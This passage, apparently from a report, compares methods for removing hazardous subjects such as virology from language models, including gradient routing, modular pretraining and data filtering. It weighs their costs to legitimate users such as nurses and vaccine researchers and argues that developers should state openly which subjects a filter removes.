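A developer can try to control where the model stores what it learns, instead of removing text before training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposed doing this with gradients, the adjustments to a model's parameters that would improve its predictions of a text. Normally a text can change any parameter. With gradient routing, the text's label determines which parameters it can change, and after training the developer can delete the parameters assigned to a particular label.

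Shilov and colleagues, in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of this to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology, including 64 of its 4,096 hidden units. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parts. For a tenth of the other articles, the team switched the reserved parts off so the model would learn to work without them. The remaining articles could change any part of the model.

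They compared this model with two they trained on filtered data. A weak filter removed only biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The model with gradient routing was worse at biology than either filtered model. It did better on the neighbouring subjects than the strictly filtered model, but worse than the weakly filtered one. Gradient routing made training on general knowledge about 5% to 6% less efficient.

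Gradient routing also works better when the labels miss some text. In the experiment mentioned earlier with stories in two languages, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parts, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained models with a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch on any combination of the four, so a single training run produces 16 versions of the model. In tests with models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching modules off had nearly the same effect as filtering the training data, and both methods removed more of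 the unwanted ability in larger models.

The modules clearly worked better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels. The filtered models predicted text on the unwanted subjects as well as an unfiltered model does after 85% of its training, so filtering had removed very little. The model with modules predicted that text only as well as an unfiltered model does after 60% of its training.

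The virology module learns from all kinds of virology papers, so switching it off removes harmless and dangerous knowledge together. The advantage over a filter is that a developer can switch the module back on for a vaccine laboratory. If a filter wrongly removes a vaccine paper, the model never learns from it. Roland and colleagues also warn that if wanted and unwanted abilities overlap heavily, no method may be able to separate them cleanly.

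Some methods make false positives more harmful. *DETER* (2026) describes filtering medical text out of ordinary training and also training the model to be worse at predicting such text. If a classifier wrongly selects a harmless document for both purposes, the model doesn't learn from it in ordinary training and is also trained to predict it poorly. The extra step did make the removed knowledge harder to restore. The largest model, with about a billion parameters, had to train on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone, though both are tiny amounts of text.

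### The case for removing the whole subject

Since nearly all these methods end up removing a subject, a developer could do so deliberately. The labels would be much easier to get, because the developer wouldn't need scarce experts to judge each paper's uplift. An outside auditor could also check the labels without access to secret information.

The developer also wouldn't have to assemble a collection of the most dangerous papers, which would be a hazard if it leaked. An accurate danger filter carries a similar risk, because someone who stole it could run it over the scientific literature to find the most useful papers for an attack. A virology filter would only identify virology papers.

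Removing a whole subject also leaves a margin for error. Experts misjudge uplift, as the forecasts for the laboratory trial showed, and a filter that removes all of virology would catch a paper they wrongly considered harmless. It would also catch a paper that looks harmless today but becomes dangerous when someone publishes a missing step next year. This margin matters most for models with open weights, whose parameters anyone can download. O'Brien and colleagues stress that users can modify such models however they like, and a developer who discovers a missed document after release can't recall the copies.

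But the margin covers only the chosen subject, so the filter misses advice on evading a supplier's safety checks. A developer who widens the filter to catch such advice will soon be removing material on business and logistics as well.

### Who would miss the knowledge

The lost knowledge may matter to few people. Most users of a chatbot will never ask about the molecular details of how a virus replicates, and a biologist who needs them could apply for access to a fuller model. For models whose weights stay private, Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered version to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer could make the capable version by training the filtered one on the removed text, instead of training a new one from scratch. Gradient routing would be simpler still, since one training run produces both versions.

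Even if only one user in 500 needed virology, removing the subject from a service with 100 million users would fail 200,000 people. They would include nurses, science teachers and local health officials as well as researchers, and many would have no institution to vouch for them. Demand would also rise sharply during an outbreak, when people can't wait weeks for approval.

The number of people affected depends on where the developer draws the boundary. Removing only research-level virology would inconvenience a fairly small group of specialists. In practice, filters have removed more than that. O'Brien and colleagues' filter, for example, removed a review of Crohn's disease. The researchers acknowledge that removing so much data could affect a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

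A model that lacks a subject may also give wrong answers instead of responding "I don't know." Rathi and Radford asked their models how adults usually get botulism, a dangerous form of food poisoning. One model with token filtering listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. Another, asked how to tell a cold from Covid, described a cold as a lack of heat. These models were small. A larger one would probably make less obvious mistakes, which a patient might find harder to spot.

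Trusted access also works only while the developer controls the model. Anyone who has the weights and suitable text can train the missing subject back in, which cost less than $100 for the protein models of Maiwald and colleagues. The developer of an open model can't offer the knowledge to vaccine researchers and deny it to everyone else who has the same files.

Removing a whole subject is therefore easiest to defend for an open-weight model and a narrow, research-level subject that few people outside the field use. It is hardest to defend for a general assistant that clinics and the public rely on for medical information, especially if the developer controls access and could screen dangerous questions instead.

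### Saying what the filter removes

A developer who chooses to remove a whole subject should say so, because a filter's precision depends on its stated purpose. In the earlier example of a million documents, the virology filter had a precision of 1% at detecting dangerous material, but its precision would be 100% if its purpose were to remove virology.

| | Filter that openly removes virology | Filter that claims to detect danger |
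|---|---|---|
| What the developer must show | It removes virology and little else | It separates dangerous from harmless virology |
| Harmless virology that it removes | A known cost | A mistake |
| Dangerous text on other subjects that it keeps | Outside its purpose | A mistake |

O'Brien and colleagues say they filter by topic. Chen and colleagues say their filter targets harmful information, so it has to meet the stricter standard in the right-hand column. They published no test within a single subject that would show whether it does.

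If the developer announces the subject in advance, doctors and public health agencies can object before training begins, and safety teams know they still need other protection against dangerous text outside that subject. The developer can also train the model to say that it doesn't cover virology and to direct people to a source that does.
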